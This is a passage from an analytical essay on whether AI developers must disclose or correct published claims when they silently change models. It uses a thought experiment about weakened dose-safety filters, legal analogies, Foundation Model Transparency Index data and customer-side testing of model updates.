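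A promise to announce every update covers even harmless ones, but a duty of honesty applies only if silence would mislead people. The developer can also satisfy the duty of honesty by withdrawing the misleading claim.

Amazon's practice makes it doubtful that anyone who publishes cards implicitly promises to keep them current. Wan and colleagues record that in 2024 Amazon wrote of its Titan models, "We will notify customers when we release a new version," and promised them time to switch. In 2025 it wrote that it did not publicly disclose versioning protocols for its newer Nova models. Because the statements cover different models, they don't show that Amazon broke its word. But the 2024 statement shows that a company can promise notice explicitly when it wants to, which makes it harder to infer the same promise from a table of test scores.

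### Three developers and one filter

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sell identical models to companies that run medical chatbots. Each has a filter that blocks dangerous advice about doses. In April the filter catches 99% of dangerous requests. In May each developer switches to a cheaper filter and tells nobody. Each developer's own tests show that the new filter catches only 90%. A chatbot that gets 200 dangerous requests a day now lets through 20 of them instead of two.

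The developers differ only in what they have published:

- Alder has published a price and a model name.
- Birch has published a card with the 99% figure, and its sales page links to the card.
- Cedar has published the same card and has promised a week's notice of any change to its filters.

Alder has broken no commitment, and it has no published claim to correct. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court called this kind of silence a "pure omission" and held that investors can't sue over it under the main rule against securities fraud. But if Alder knows that patients depend on the filter, it was wrong to provide a worse service and put people in danger without warning them, whether or not it ever published a card. This is true even though its customers knew they were buying an unspecified filter.

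A company that reads Birch's card in June and signs up has been misled, even though the card is dated April and the figure was correct then, because Birch knew the figure no longer held. The court in *Macquarie* distinguished pure omissions from half-truths, which are true as far as they go but leave out something critical. Birch's card has become a half-truth, so Birch's conduct toward new customers is deceptive, though it hasn't broken a promise. Existing customers have a weaker complaint, which depends on whether they still had reason to rely on the card.

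Cedar has deceived its new customers in the same way and has also broken its promise to all of them. Changing the story shows that these are separate wrongs.

| Developer | Worse filter, no notice | Better filter, no notice | Worse filter, same-day notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Poor service and a failure to warn | No wrong | Poor service |
| Birch | Deception of new customers | No wrong | Poor service, but no deception |
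| Cedar | Deception and breach | Breach | Breach, because it promised a week |

If silence alone were a breach, Birch would have committed one by installing a better filter without saying so, which is hard to believe. The argument from reliance correctly implies that Birch wronged its new customers, but it mislabels what Birch did. It also gives no grounds for faulting Alder, whose patients are in just as much danger.

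### Objections to a duty to tell

Birch would still have had to speak up in May. Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to object to such a duty because of the cost, the added exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. Other objections don't depend on the developer's own interests.

A detailed announcement of a new filter could help attackers look for ways around it. Anthropic made a version of this point when it defended Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard. But a developer can usually give a general notice instead, such as "We tightened our biology filters on June 3, and some harmless questions may now fail." A nursing school could then understand why its questions were failing, and an attacker would learn little about how to get around the filter.

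If a fault has switched a filter off, the developer should repair it first and publish the dates afterward. The hardest case is a filter that the developer has deliberately and permanently weakened, as Birch did, because waiting would never make a notice safe. Birch could still take down the 99% figure without describing the new filter's weak points. Attackers can also find a weak filter by trying it, so they may learn of the change before customers do if the developer stays silent.

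Some evidence suggests that companies can disclose more about security than they fear. Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 companies describe how they protect their models' weights from theft, and judged that disclosing this much detail weakens security little, if at all. Anthropic and Google are among the eight, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. However, the finding concerns protections against theft, and a filter that anyone can probe may be easier to defeat than those protections.

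A customer who gets an email about every edited prompt will soon stop opening them. Securities regulators faced a similar problem and didn't require continuous disclosure. The court in *Gallagher* explained that American companies file a full report each year and update only some of it each quarter, with faster updates when they sell new shares. A developer could likewise log every change, email customers only when a change makes a claim it still makes misleading, and revise its cards on a regular schedule. Reporting triggers like those Abraham and Bucknall propose could help it decide which changes to email customers about.

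Few customers would read the full log, but they wouldn't need to until something broke. Current logs are more likely to contain too little than too much. All 13 companies in the transparency index publish a changelog, but Abraham and Bucknall found that at most four of the nine developers they studied document changes in the behaviour of existing versions.

Customers should test updates for themselves, and Chishti and colleagues describe how a company that builds on a model could do so. The company first writes down what the model must do, for example that its database code passes at least 95% of tests and that every structured output is valid. It then groups its test prompts by the kind of damage a failure would cause, so that a good average can't hide a serious fault. Finally, it holds back any update that fails.

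A manual test of the idea ran 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Results stayed mostly reliable for database and login code, but not for tasks with a strict output format. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task required Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in unrequested data. A company could easily miss such faults if it looked only at overall accuracy.

This is good advice for a company deciding whether to move from one model to another. It works less well for a silent update, because the customer's tests can't block a change that the developer has already made. They can only detect it, and the customer may have no older version to return to. Chishti and colleagues concede that without more openness from providers, customers work "under partial observability".

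A company that tests only how much money a model awards can also record an improvement when bias has grown elsewhere. Facchini had a DeepSeek model and its successor act as investors. Among founders who received funding, the extra amount that went to graduates of elite universities fell from about €30,400 with the older model to €9,400 with the successor. But the successor funded other graduates much less often, and the gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points.

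Facchini holds the provider responsible for the model and its name, and the customer responsible for relying on an old result. That seems fair, but it gives customers a reason to want notice as well as a duty to test, because they can repeat an audit after each change only if they know about the change. A person who uses a chatbot at home can't reasonably run a test suite.

### Publishing less

A more troubling objection is that if developers must correct whatever they publish, they may decide to publish as little as Alder did in the thought experiment. Alder published the least and so is accountable for the least.

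Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored major developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 had lower scores in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95.

Much of that fall may come from the way the index works. In 2025, its researchers replaced or altered all but nine of the questions and made several stricter. They also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports about themselves, but only 30% did in 2025. The researchers wrote the reports for the other companies they scored,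 and those reports earned about half as many points on average. Mistral was one of these companies, so its refusal to participate may explain some of its drop.

Some of the decline is real, because companies stopped answering questions they had answered before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* points out that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

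The scores don't show that fear of liability caused any of this. Anthropic withheld answers to 27 questions to protect "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google mentioned trade secrets and the risk of others copying its methods. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting a model's risks could expose a company to lawsuits, which might explain why companies publish much more about capabilities than about risks. But that is their inference, and it concerns admitting to a risk, whereas correcting an old claim may reduce a developer's risk of being sued.

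Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored 11.2 points higher than those that didn't, but this doesn't show that binding rules make companies more open. Wan and colleagues think the Code was too new to have had an effect, and companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign. Companies also earn a point on the index for disclosing something, whether or not it is still true months later, so a company could keep a high score while its published claims went out of date.

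A fairer test would ask the same companies the same questions before and after a duty to correct took effect, and compare them with companies the duty didn't cover. The 2025 scores can't be used as the later measurement, because the researchers finished them before California's SB 53 came into force and before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The scores do show that disclosure can shrink even when developers face little legal pressure, so allowing developers to leave old claims uncorrected doesn't guarantee that they will keep publishing.

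Developers might also respond by writing more vaguely, which would be harder to notice. Birch could replace its 99% figure with "strong protection against dangerous advice", a phrase that almost no change of filter would make false. It has less reason to do this if the duty is easy to meet. Birch would only have had to add one dated line to its card, saying that the figure described the April filter and that it had since installed another. A guarantee that the filter would never get worse would have been much harder to keep.

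Even a duty to correct that is easy to meet would not cover Alder's silence, because Alder has nothing to correct. Only a rule that requires developers to publish certain facts in the first place would cover it. SB 53 imposes such a requirement on the largest developers for catastrophic risks, but it probably would not cover a filter for dangerous doses.
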